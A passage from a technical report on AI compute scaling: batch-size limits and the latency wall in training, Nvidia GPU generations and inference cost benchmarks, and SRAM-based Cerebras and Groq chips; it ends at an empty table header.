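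The critical batch size seems to depend little on model size but a good deal on the amount of training data. *Power Lines* (2025) cites an earlier fit, from a model with 302 million weights, that puts it at 22.91·D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For a run of 30 trillion tokens, this gives about 49 million. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) estimates a slightly different quantity, the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, as 0.667·D^0.566, or about 28 million tokens for the same run. Both figures are extrapolations from much smaller runs, and other published fits have exponents from 0.38 to 0.69.

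The limit also depends on the optimizer. Most of these measurements used AdamW, the usual choice for language models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with two newer optimizers, SOAP and Muon, on models of up to 72 billion weights. With the newer optimizers, training stayed stable and lost no quality at batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. The largest models in the comparison had experts, which make large batches easier to handle. If each token goes to 6 of 512 experts, a batch of 100 million tokens gives each expert only about 1.2 million, and only the shared parts of the model process the full batch. The researchers work for Nvidia, which sells the clusters that large batches would fill, so an independent test at this scale would be useful.

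### Ninety days for 500,000 updates

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million. The run needs 500,000 updates. To finish in 90 days, each update can take up to 15.6 seconds, which is a long time for a computer. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common rule of thumb, a model should have one weight for every 20 training tokens, so this one would have 1.5 trillion. Training it would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which about 87,000 GPUs could complete in the 90 days if each sustained 400 trillion operations a second.

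Now suppose the data grow tenfold but the batch can't grow. The run needs 5 million updates, so each has to finish in 1.6 seconds. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model also grows tenfold. Each update then involves ten times the arithmetic in a tenth of the time, so the developer needs a hundred times as many GPUs. Because these GPUs share a batch no bigger than before, most of the extra division of work has to happen inside the layers, which requires the most communication.

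The table continues the example. The last column lets the batch grow with the data to the power 0.47, as in the earlier fit.

| Training data (trillion tokens) | Compute (FLOP) | Seconds per update, batch fixed at 60 million | Seconds per update, growing batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 300 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 × 10³⁰ | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| 30,000 | 2.7 × 10³² | 0.016 | 0.4 |

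### The latency wall

At some point, the time available for an update falls below the time taken by delays alone. Epoch AI called this point the latency wall in a 2024 study of what could limit training by 2030. A standard layer needs eight multiplications per update, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. On an A100, even a tiny multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, and adding up the results within a server of eight GPUs takes about 9 more, for a total of about 110 microseconds per layer. If the GPUs that share a layer are spread across 16 servers, the total rises to 400 microseconds per layer, or 40 milliseconds per update for a model with 100 layers.

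In the table, a run with a fixed batch and 100 layers would reach 40 milliseconds per update at about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI put the wall between 2 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³² FLOP for batches of 60 million tokens, the size people had guessed for GPT-4. If batches can grow with the cube root of model size, the range becomes 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. Both ranges assume the Chinchilla rule and runs of at most nine months.

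Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reached a similar figure, about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, from different assumptions: three months of training, batches of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks of layers with two multiplications each, and 9 microseconds per multiplication, communication included. In their formula,

largest possible run ∝ ( batch size / layers × training time / delay )²

The square appears because a developer who can fit in twice as many updates can use twice the data and, by the Chinchilla rule, a model twice as large. Cutting all delays tenfold, which the two authors consider about the most possible with anything like present technology, would raise the limit a hundredfold.

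In their simulation of H100s in servers of eight, efficiency dropped at a much smaller scale than the latency wall. Each GPU fell below 80 per cent of the arithmetic rate it could sustain alone when training runs reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models. The cause is bandwidth, because each GPU has too little arithmetic to do for the amount of data it must move. A developer can go beyond this limit by buying more GPUs, which still makes the run faster, although each GPU does less useful work. Past the latency wall, extra GPUs do not make the run any faster, which is Amdahl's law applied to training.

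### How far away the limits are

When the two studies came out in 2024, the largest known training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 400 times below the point where efficiency starts to fall and 400,000 times below the wall. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If that rate has held, the largest runs in autumn 2026 would use around 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still about 25 times below the point where efficiency starts to fall.

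Money and electricity may limit training runs before latency does. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars, and Epoch AI expected the supply of power and chips to limit runs to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. On those figures, developers would run into the bandwidth problem this decade but not the latency wall.

Later work mostly puts the limits higher. In their simulation, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that batch size grows with compute to the power 1/6, reaching about 27 million tokens at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. When they instead used a rule from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with an exponent of 0.33, the efficiency limit rose to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, data grow with the square root of compute, so the two fits quoted above imply that batch size grows with compute to the power 0.24 or 0.28. Both exponents lie between 1/6 and 0.33, which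 suggests that the 2024 baseline was too pessimistic, perhaps by a lot.

The results with SOAP and Muon support the same conclusion. Their batches of 100 million tokens are 25 times as large as the batch in the simple formula. A model that uses only a ninth of its weights per token, as Nvidia's largest did, needs a batch three times as large to keep the same limit, so most of the gain remains. In theory, the limit would move to around 10³³ FLOP. But Nvidia trained its models on at most 3 trillion tokens, and nobody has shown that such batches work for a model with trillions of weights.

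However, developers often depart from the assumptions in a way that lowers the wall. They train a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to serve. At 200 tokens per weight instead of 20, the same compute involves about three times as many tokens, and under the formula the wall is reached at a tenth of the compute.

### Gwern's case for a hedge

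All these estimates assume that training will keep using large batches. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what would happen if that changed after a company had spent 50 billion dollars or more on GPUs. If training became mostly a search through many possible answers, the work would be more parallel, and the company would only have overpaid, perhaps by 20 per cent, to put all its chips in one place. If training became much more serial, a single run might be able to use only a few dozen or a hundred GPUs, and adding the rest would slow it down.

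Gwern suggests several ways training could become more serial. Someone might find an optimizer that learns far more from each example but is hard to spread over many chips. New model designs might have to process text in order even during training. Or training might work best with millions or billions of updates on tiny batches, each chosen based on the one before. Whoever had the chip that could complete a single update fastest would then win. If that chip were 50 times as fast as a GPU, a run that took its owner six months would take a competitor using GPUs 25 years. Gwern puts the probability of this shift below 25 per cent and recommends that anyone spending 100 billion dollars on GPUs spend at least 100 million on a hedge, such as options to buy chips from Cerebras.

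So far, the evidence on optimizers goes against the first of these routes. SOAP and Muon approximate the kind of method Gwern had in mind, since they use information about how weights interact and they learn more from each token than AdamW does. But they tolerate larger batches, not smaller ones. They are somewhat harder to distribute because they need whole tables of weights, while AdamW can treat each weight separately. Nvidia's engineers dealt with that by assigning complete layers to different GPUs.

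A serial method that could use only 100 of a million GPUs would also have to match the full cluster with a ten-thousandth of the computing power, or learn something that large batches can't teach at all. A chip 50 times as fast would narrow that gap but not close it. The evidence for the figure of 50 is also weak. Gwern cites Cerebras marketing material in which one step of an equation solver takes 28 microseconds, against about 2,000 on a cluster of ordinary processors. That is a factor of about 70, though Gwern writes "more than 200", and the comparison involves neither GPUs nor a language model. The 25-year delay assumes that the competitor never gets a similar chip. A competitor who bought one two years later would finish about two years behind.

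Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from how well they score, makes training somewhat more serial. At 100 tokens a second, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes 17 minutes to write. If every update had to wait for a new answer of that length, fewer than 8,000 updates would fit in 90 days. Faster chips would shorten that wait. However, thousands of GPUs can generate different answers at the same time, so training can still use a large cluster.

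The hedge can make sense even if Gwern's probability is much too high. If a company owned $100 billion of GPUs and had a 1% chance of losing half their value, its expected loss would be $500 million, five times the price of the hedge. The loss would probably be smaller, since the GPUs could still serve the finished model to customers. The options would also be worth little if Cerebras couldn't make enough chips when everyone wanted them.

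## Cost and power across generations of Nvidia's AI chips

Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about every two years, and each has done far more arithmetic per second than the one before. Clock rates have risen little, and the delay in fetching data from memory has hardly changed. The total output of a rack has therefore grown much faster than the speed of a single answer.

### Four generations compared

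The table covers one GPU from each generation: the A100, the H100, the Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 racks, and the Rubin GPU in its Vera Rubin racks. Arithmetic rates are theoretical peaks in trillions of operations per second.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Blackwell in GB200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 312 | 989 | about 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Arithmetic in the shortest floating-point format | 312 (16-bit) | 1,979 (8-bit) | about 10,000 (4-bit) | 35,000 (4-bit) |
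| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8.0 | 19.2 |
| Clock rate (GHz) | 1.41 | 1.78 | not listed | not listed |
| Maximum power per GPU (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,800–2,300 (unconfirmed) |
| Transistors (billions) | 54 | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Price (estimates) | $12,000 | $26,000–30,000 | $37,000 | no reliable figure |

Most of the specifications are Nvidia's own, including those from its H100 datasheet and Vera Rubin product page. The clock rates come from *H100 white paper*, an online summary of an Nvidia document. The power figure for Blackwell comes from Sun's personal web page on these systems, and the range for Rubin comes from AgentWiki, an unofficial site that lists two power settings. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt facility, or 2.5 kilowatts each including their share of cooling and other equipment, so those GPUs presumably run nearer the lower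 setting.

Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The other two prices follow from Epoch AI's index of performance per dollar. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) estimate that owning a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, including electricity and the data centre, compared with $1.84 for a GPU in a GB200 rack. They work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware and estimates its costs.

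Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin is higher than the one in the table. At the launch in January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, five times the GB200 figure. But Nvidia labels this a "sparse" rate on its product page, meaning that the chip reaches it by keeping two values in every group of four and skipping the rest. Without this shortcut, Rubin's rate is 3.5 times the GB200's. Ibarra and colleagues report that Nvidia has published no data on how much accuracy a model loses with the shortcut, and that hardly anyone used an earlier form of sparsity that Nvidia introduced with the A100.

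### Where the gains come from

In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100. It has 528 tensor cores, the units that multiply tables of numbers, compared with the A100's 432. The extra cores make it 1.22 times as fast, and a faster clock contributes another factor of 1.26. The rest of the gain comes from each tensor core doing about twice as much work per clock cycle. Better transistors made this possible, as Nvidia fitted 80 billion of them on a chip about the size of the A100. The H100 also uses 75 per cent more power than the A100.

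Most of Blackwell's gain in 16-bit speed came from a larger package. Each GPU has two pieces of silicon, or dies, that work as one. The pair is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so each die is only about 1.26 times as fast. A second die helps anyone short of space or fast links, but it adds to the manufacturing cost and power use.

Rubin, like Blackwell, has two dies. Hashrate Index, a trade site, puts their total at 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times Blackwell's count. The 16-bit rate also rose by a factor of 1.6, while the 4-bit rate rose more than twice as much. Ibarra and colleagues attribute the larger 4-bit gain partly to tensor cores that multiply longer rows of short numbers at each step.

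Multiplying shorter numbers takes much less circuitry. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by hand takes about n² small multiplications, and the size of a multiplier circuit also grows roughly as n², so halving the digits cuts the circuit to about a quarter of its size. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and are faster to read. The peak rate rose 112-fold from the A100 at 16 bits to Rubin at 4 bits, which combines a 12.8-fold gain at constant precision with an 8.75-fold gain from the change of format.

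This source of growth is running out, because a 4-bit number has few bits left to remove. Rubin can use a different method to store weights in about three bits each. Each weight is stored as a 3-bit code for one of eight values in a small table, which is shared by a block of 512 weights. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, an open model, would take up 1,094 gigabytes in this format, compared with about 1,490 in a common 4-bit one. The chip still multiplies at 8 bits, so the savings are in memory and reading time. Whether models stay as accurate will depend on how well engineers choose the tables.

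### Growth in throughput and growth in serial speed

The next table converts the specifications into yearly rates of change. Arithmetic per watt is given as a range because Rubin has two power settings. The change in clock speed is measured from the V100 of 2017, which ran at 1.53 gigahertz.

| Measure | Period | Total change | Growth per year | What it mainly improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic per dollar | 2020–2024 | 2.6× | 27% | Throughput |
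| 16-bit arithmetic per watt | 2020–2026 | 2.2–2.8× | 14–19% | Throughput |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 2020–2026 | 9.6× | 46% | Throughput and, less, serial speed |
| Clock rate | 2017–2022 | 1.16× | 3% | Serial speed |

Arithmetic per watt grew much faster for models that can use lower-precision numbers. It rose 20- to 25-fold between the A100 at 16 bits and Rubin at 4 bits. For work that needs 16 bits, Rubin may be no better than Blackwell, because it does 1.6 times the arithmetic for 1.5 to 1.9 times the power. At SemiAnalysis's hourly costs, a dollar buys about 18 per cent less 16-bit arithmetic on Rubin than on a Blackwell GB200, but 80 per cent more 4-bit arithmetic.

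Memory bandwidth has grown 9.6-fold in six years, but if Erdil's cube-root rule holds, that raises the top speed of a large model split across many GPUs only about 2.1-fold. Shorter delays would help more. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, bandwidth rises two- to threefold per generation, while the delay before data arrive from memory hasn't improved at all. The links between GPUs have improved somewhat. Rubin needs fewer back-and-forth messages than Blackwell to send data to another GPU, although Ibarra and colleagues note that Blackwell's delays were several times those of Google's and Amazon's chips.

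### Trends in price, efficiency and power

Epoch AI's index reflects what companies buy better than a comparison of four chips does, because it covers 24 types of AI chip and weights each by the money spent on it every quarter. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's measured performance.

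For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on whole systems, about 500 AI supercomputers in all. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when those systems began operating. All the rates in the table are factors per year.

| Quantity | Source and period | Yearly factor | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 1.36–1.66 |
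| Supercomputer performance, 16-bit | Pilz and colleagues, 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | same | 1.6 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Performance per chip | same | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Hardware cost | same | 1.9 | 1.8–2.1 |
| Power | same | 2.0 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Performance per watt | same | 1.34 | 1.25–1.43 |

The yearly factor of 1.49 is an average over uneven growth. Performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and its close relative the H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The index also includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which Epoch AI prices at what the two companies pay their manufacturers. Google's TPU v6e has nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar, partly because the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit margin, which Google doesn't pay on its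 own chips.

Estimates of how fast energy efficiency improves vary more. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, another Epoch AI analysis, by Rahman, tracks the best chips and uses data from before Blackwell. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the efficiency of GPUs used in machine learning doubled every three years, or rose about 26 per cent a year. The figure from Pilz and colleagues lies between these two rates. It includes cooling and other equipment, but these were already close to the ideal, so nearly all the improvement came from new chips.

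Total power can rise while each operation takes less energy, because

power = operations per second × energy per operation

If performance grows 2.5-fold in a year and performance per watt grows 1.34-fold, power should grow by a factor of 2.5/1.34, or about 1.9, close to the measured 2.0. The fastest system at the start of 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, needed 13 megawatts. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, 23 times as much, but was more than 50 times as fast, so the energy per operation fell by more than half. Owners used the better efficiency to do more computing rather than save electricity. A single GPU also now uses at least four times as much power as an A100.

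If the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main obstacle, though companies could partly avoid it by spreading a training run over several sites. Their data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and their performance figures are theoretical peaks.

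### What a fast token costs on each system

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, to measure what these gains do for users. It launched in October 2025 as *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025). For each combination of model, hardware and software, the testers vary the batch size and the number of GPUs per copy of the model, and plot total tokens per GPU against the speed each user gets.

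SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports such curves for May 2026. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, most of them in experts. Prompts and answers were about 1,000 tokens each, and both systems used 4-bit numbers and speculative decoding. The B200 is nearly the same Blackwell GPU as the one in the GB200 rack, but it comes in servers of eight instead of racks of 72. Costs are per million tokens, prompts included. The energy column is an estimate, calculated by dividing the GB200's maximum power by the measured throughput. That maximum is about 1,350 watts per GPU, including the GPU's share of the accompanying processor.

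| Tokens per second for each user | GB200: tokens per second per GPU | GB200: cost per million | GB200: joules per token | B200: tokens per second per GPU | B200: cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | $0.04 | 0.10 | 12,292 | $0.04 |
| 100 | 6,781 | $0.09 | 0.20 | 3,047 | $0.18 |
| 125 | 4,130 | $0.15 | 0.33 | 941 | $0.58 |
| 200 | 432 | $1.42 | 3.1 | 332 | $1.63 |
| 250 | 186 | $3.30 | 7.3 | 193 | $2.81 |

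On the GB200, four times the speed costs about twice as much per token, which happens to match Steinhardt's rule. Beyond that, the rule greatly underestimates the cost, which rises by a factor of 33 between 25 and 200 tokens a second, compared with the 2.8 the rule predicts. The energy estimate also rises by a factor of 33, but the true increase is probably smaller because GPUs with little arithmetic to do draw less than their maximum power.

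The two columns for the B200 isolate the effect of the links between GPUs. In each layer with experts, the GPUs send every token to the GPUs that hold its experts and then collect the results. This takes about 120 exchanges per forward pass. Within the GB200 rack, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to any of the other 71. A B200 can send at that speed only to the other seven GPUs in its server, and at 50 gigabytes a second to GPUs outside it. At 25 tokens a second, the difference hardly matters. At 125, the GB200 can spread the experts over 32 GPUs without much waiting, and each GPU produces 4.4 times as many tokens as in the B200 system. Near the top speed the advantage disappears, because both systems do best with the experts on only eight GPUs. The fastest B200 set-up reached 309 tokens a second, slightly more than the GB200's 286.

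The first measurements of Rubin come from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, and SemiAnalysis hasn't verified them. CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production rack with longer prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Ibarra and colleagues compared the results with their own July 2026 tests of the GB200 and of the GB300, an improved Blackwell rack. Per megawatt, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as many at around 200. The GB200 reached a maximum of about 250 tokens a second per user and the GB300 about 300, while Rubin still worked at 350.

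At 300 tokens a second, Rubin produced 96,446 output tokens a second per megawatt, or about 10 joules per token. At 350, it used 14 joules per token, and a million output tokens cost $4.18. These figures are per output token but include the power used to process the long prompts, so they can't be compared with the joules in the table.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of owning and running a GPU. SemiAnalysis's figures for cost and throughput imply about 3.4 kilowatts of data-centre capacity per Rubin GPU, more than Nvidia's figure of 2.5. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost 34 cents an hour, about a tenth of the GPU's total hourly cost of $3.57. Power matters more as a limit on how many GPUs a company can install than as a part of the price of each token.

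Nvidia advertises larger gains than these. It claims ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200. CoreWeave's test shows a tenfold gain at 150 tokens a second over a GB200 running 2025 software, but less than a threefold gain at low speeds. In August 2026 Nvidia claimed up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on a newer test of long coding sessions, a result pending review by SemiAnalysis. In SemiAnalysis's own tests, the GB200 had up to 55 times the H100's throughput at 75 tokens a second. Gains this large tend to appear at speeds close to the older system's maximum, where it has almost no throughput left. Customers who need those speeds do benefit from these gains, but the figures don't describe the chip's performance in general.

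Software also changes the curves. TileRT, an open-source engine, combines all the steps into one program that keeps running, which avoids the delay of launching a separate program for each step. On eight B200s it served GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, at 340 tokens a second, against 181 for the best earlier result on a GB300 rack. TileRT can handle only one request at a time on those eight GPUs, so each token is expensive. But new software alone nearly doubled the top speed, about what the cube-root rule would give for six years of growth in memory bandwidth. With short prompts, the best conventional software reached 256 tokens a second with 4-bit weights. If reading the weights were the only limit, an eight-GPU B200 server could reach about 3,000 tokens a second, so delays set the speed here, as Erdil argued.

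### Why token prices fall faster than chip costs

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than the cost of arithmetic. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares earlier estimates. Epoch AI found that token prices for a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the score. Erol and colleagues found that the expected cost of one correct answer to a mathematics problem fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024.

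A 49 per cent improvement in chips' performance per dollar over a year would alone cut the cost of a token by about a third. If the price falls tenfold in that year, other causes account for a factor of about 6.7. Even in the slowest of these cases, a 3.2-fold fall, other causes account for a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.49 for the chips.

Software is another cause. *NVIDIA Blackwell Raises Bar in New InferenceMAX Benchmarks*, a post by Harris on Nvidia's own blog, reports that better software cut the cost per token of the open model gpt-oss on B200s to a fifth within two months. SemiAnalysis measured a more than hundredfold improvement in 26 days when AMD's engineers adapted their software to the new model DeepSeek V4, but performance started at an almost unusable one or two tokens a second per user, so there is no reason to expect such gains to continue. The GB200 is a steadier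 example. At 200 tokens a second, Rubin's tokens cost a fifth as much as the GB200's with 2025 software, but a third as much with the software of July 2026. Software alone had therefore made the GB200's tokens roughly 40 per cent cheaper in about a year.

Smaller models are another cause of the fall in price. Developers keep finding ways to reach an old benchmark score with fewer weights, or with fewer weights active for each token, which makes each token cheaper on the same chip. A smaller model may match the old one on the benchmark but not on other tasks, in which case the price for general use has fallen less than the benchmark comparison suggests.

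Sellers can also lower prices by accepting a smaller profit margin or serving tokens more slowly. In the May 2026 tests, the same model on the same GB200 rack cost 33 times as much per token at 200 tokens a second as at 25. A provider could therefore cut its price severalfold without any technical progress by using larger batches and serving tokens more slowly. If a price series leaves out the speed of each service, readers can't tell whether a price fell for this reason or because the chips improved.

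The comparison of Rubin with the GB200 on July 2026 software comes closest to isolating the effect of the hardware, because the model and the speed are the same. Rubin's tokens cost about two-thirds as much as the GB200's at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about a third as much at 200 to 250. So Rubin cut the cost of fast tokens by a larger fraction than that of slow ones, although the top speed in these tests rose only from about 250 to 350 tokens a second.

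## Cerebras and Groq chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Rubin, like Nvidia's earlier AI chips, reads a model's weights from HBM. Cerebras and Groq built processors that store the weights in SRAM beside the arithmetic units instead. Such systems now generate a single answer at roughly 750 to 3,400 tokens a second, depending on the model.

### What SRAM gains and what it costs

Cerebras's current processor, the WSE-3, reads its SRAM at 21,000 trillion bytes a second, about 1,100 times the rate at which a Rubin GPU reads its HBM. The WSE-3 could read its entire SRAM in two microseconds.

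On-chip memory has the drawback of small capacity. SRAM normally needs six transistors to store a bit, while HBM needs one transistor and a capacitor, and makers stack HBM chips a dozen high. The WSE-3 takes up most of a silicon wafer and holds 44 gigabytes, while a single Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, a SemiAnalysis article, estimate that 24 Cerebras systems cost about as much as five GB300 racks. The 24 systems hold about one terabyte of SRAM, and the five racks hold 100 terabytes of HBM.

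Better manufacturing won't close this gap soon, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Between its second and third generations, Cerebras moved from a 7-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one and gained only 10 per cent more SRAM. The most common 3-nanometre process doesn't shrink SRAM cells any further.

Fast memory also reduces what an operator gains from batching. In Erdil's formula, arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights at a batch size of p·C/(2·B). The WSE-3 can do 15.6 quadrillion 16-bit operations and read 21 quadrillion bytes per second, so with two-byte weights the formula gives about 0.7. On paper, a single request is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, whereas the GPU in the earlier example needed 143. An operator therefore can't make tokens much cheaper by using larger batches and serving each user more slowly, as is possible on a GPU.

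Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion operations a second, but Xie and his co-authors point out that this assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications. Without skipping, the rate is 15.6 quadrillion, which is about four times Rubin's 16-bit rate, using more than 25 times as much silicon.

### A processor the size of a wafer

Chipmakers normally print many identical dies on a wafer and cut them apart. The printing equipment can expose only about 858 square millimetres at once, which limits the size of each die. Cerebras leaves 84 dies joined and runs wires across the strips where the saw would cut. The resulting chip is a square 21.5 centimetres on each side. It has 900,000 small processing cores, each next to its own share of the SRAM.

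Every wafer has defects, so Cerebras makes 970,000 cores on each one and leaves some unused. It also orders special masks for each batch of wafers so that the upper wiring routes signals around the faulty cores. Xie and colleagues estimate that the bare wafer costs around $20,000. The complete system, the CS-3, needs custom power and cooling parts to feed 25 kilowatts into one piece of silicon and carry the heat away. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a CS-3 and its companion server cost $450,000.

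The wafer's connections to the outside are its weakest feature. The WSE-3 can exchange only 150 gigabytes a second with other machines, a sixth of what one Blackwell GPU can exchange within its rack. All 84 dies must be identical for the wiring between them to line up, so Cerebras can't add circuits for external links only to the dies at the edge. If it added them to every die, most of the circuits would be unused in the middle of the wafer.

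Large models don't fit on one wafer, and the links between wafers are too slow to split a layer across several. Cerebras therefore gives each wafer a block of consecutive layers, similar to pipeline parallelism in training. For each new token, one wafer passes a short list of numbers to the next. This adds little time to a single answer, because the layers have to run in order anyway. But as in training, keeping twelve wafers busy takes at least twelve requests in progress, and each request's KV cache uses scarce SRAM.

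### Hundreds of small chips on a fixed schedule

Jonathan Ross, a former Google chip engineer, founded Groq in 2016. Groq calls its chips language processing units, or LPUs. The early ones had 230 megabytes of SRAM each, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, so even a medium-sized model needed a great many of them. The current LPU, the LP30, has 500 megabytes and reads 150 trillion bytes a second.

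Splitting each layer across hundreds of chips causes the communication delays that Erdil describes. On an ordinary network, each transfer involves choosing a link, synchronising the two ends and sometimes waiting for other traffic. When the model is generating a single answer, the messages between chips are so small that these steps can take longer than moving the data.

Groq removed most of them by planning everything before the model runs. A program called a compiler works out the exact clock cycle in which each chip will do each piece of arithmetic and send each piece of data. The receiving chip uses the data in the cycle when they arrive. This works because the chips have no branching or other source of unpredictable timing, as ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports, and because special circuits correct the small drift between the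 chips' clocks. A chip can also send the first 320 bytes of a result while it computes the next, so much of the communication overlaps with arithmetic.

Groq's chips have far more external bandwidth for their size than Cerebras's wafer. According to SemiAnalysis, one LP30 has eight times the external bandwidth of a WSE-3, with about a ninetieth of the memory. Groq can therefore split the computation of one layer for a single answer across many chips, while Cerebras splits it within each wafer, using the wafer's internal wiring.

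### How many chips a trillion weights need

A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Each Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 12 wafers. Alternatively, it would need 1,000 LP30 chips, which Nvidia now sells. Nvidia puts 256 of these chips in a rack, with 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total, so the model would fill almost four racks.

| Processor | Memory | Needed at 4 bits per weight | Needed at 8 bits per weight |
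|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 12 | 23 |
| Groq's earlier chip | 230 MB | 2,174 | 4,348 |
| Groq LP30 | 500 MB | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra GPU | 288 GB | 2 | 4 |

These minimums leave almost no room for KV caches. At DeepSeek-V3's 60 kilobytes per token, a text of 100,000 tokens needs 6 gigabytes of cache, so seven such texts would fill a whole wafer. At Mistral Large 2's 360 kilobytes per token, a single text would nearly fill it. Texts of this length are common in programming. Among about 432,000 requests that SemiAnalysis collected from coding tools, the median prompt had about 96,000 tokens.

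DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open model with 1.6 trillion weights that accepts texts of up to a million tokens. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that Cerebras would need about 20 systems just to run it and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. Forty systems would cost more than $20 million and draw a megawatt.

Suppose such a cluster has 12 wafers and runs a model that uses all of its trillion weights for every token. Each token requires two trillion operations, which take about 128 microseconds. Sending data from one CS-3 to the next takes about 5 microseconds, according to Xie and colleagues, so twelve hops add 60 microseconds. The total of 188 microseconds would allow about 5,300 tokens a second. A model that uses only some of its experts for each token could in theory be even faster.

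### Speeds on named models

Real services run well below that. Cerebras reported 3,000 tokens a second in August 2025 for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a programming model that runs on the WSE-3 at more than 1,000 tokens a second. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it only as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. SemiAnalysis believes it has the same design as gpt-oss-120B and is less than a tenth the size of the full model.

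At 1,000 tokens a second, a 500-token change to a program takes half a second to write, so other delays become noticeable. While preparing the model, OpenAI cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80 per cent and halved the wait for the first token.

Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, seems to be the largest model of known size offered at about this speed. Cerebras announced that it runs the model at 981 tokens a second, 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest provider, according to *Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model 7x Faster Than GPU Clouds* (2026), a short web page that repeats the company's claim. Cerebras lists the model for business customers who pay for dedicated capacity. As recently as May 2026, the largest model on its public service had 355 billion weights.

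OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may be larger, but its size isn't public. OpenAI promises up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, 14 times the standard speed (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). *The Sol Also Rises*, a commentator's newsletter, puts the fast tiers that run on GPUs at about 100 to 150 tokens a second. Cerebras (2026) says Sol runs on its wafers with the same weights, precision and context settings as on GPUs.

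Only one of these speeds was measured independently, by Artificial Analysis, which tested a Groq rack in August 2026. The rack ran Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights, at a median of 3,431 tokens a second with prompts of 100,000 tokens, and at almost the same speed with prompts of 10,000 tokens. However, the rack belonged to Nvidia and was in one of its data centres, so the test doesn't show what speed a paying customer would get.

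| Model | Weights | System | Tokens per second for one answer | Who reported it | Price or terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
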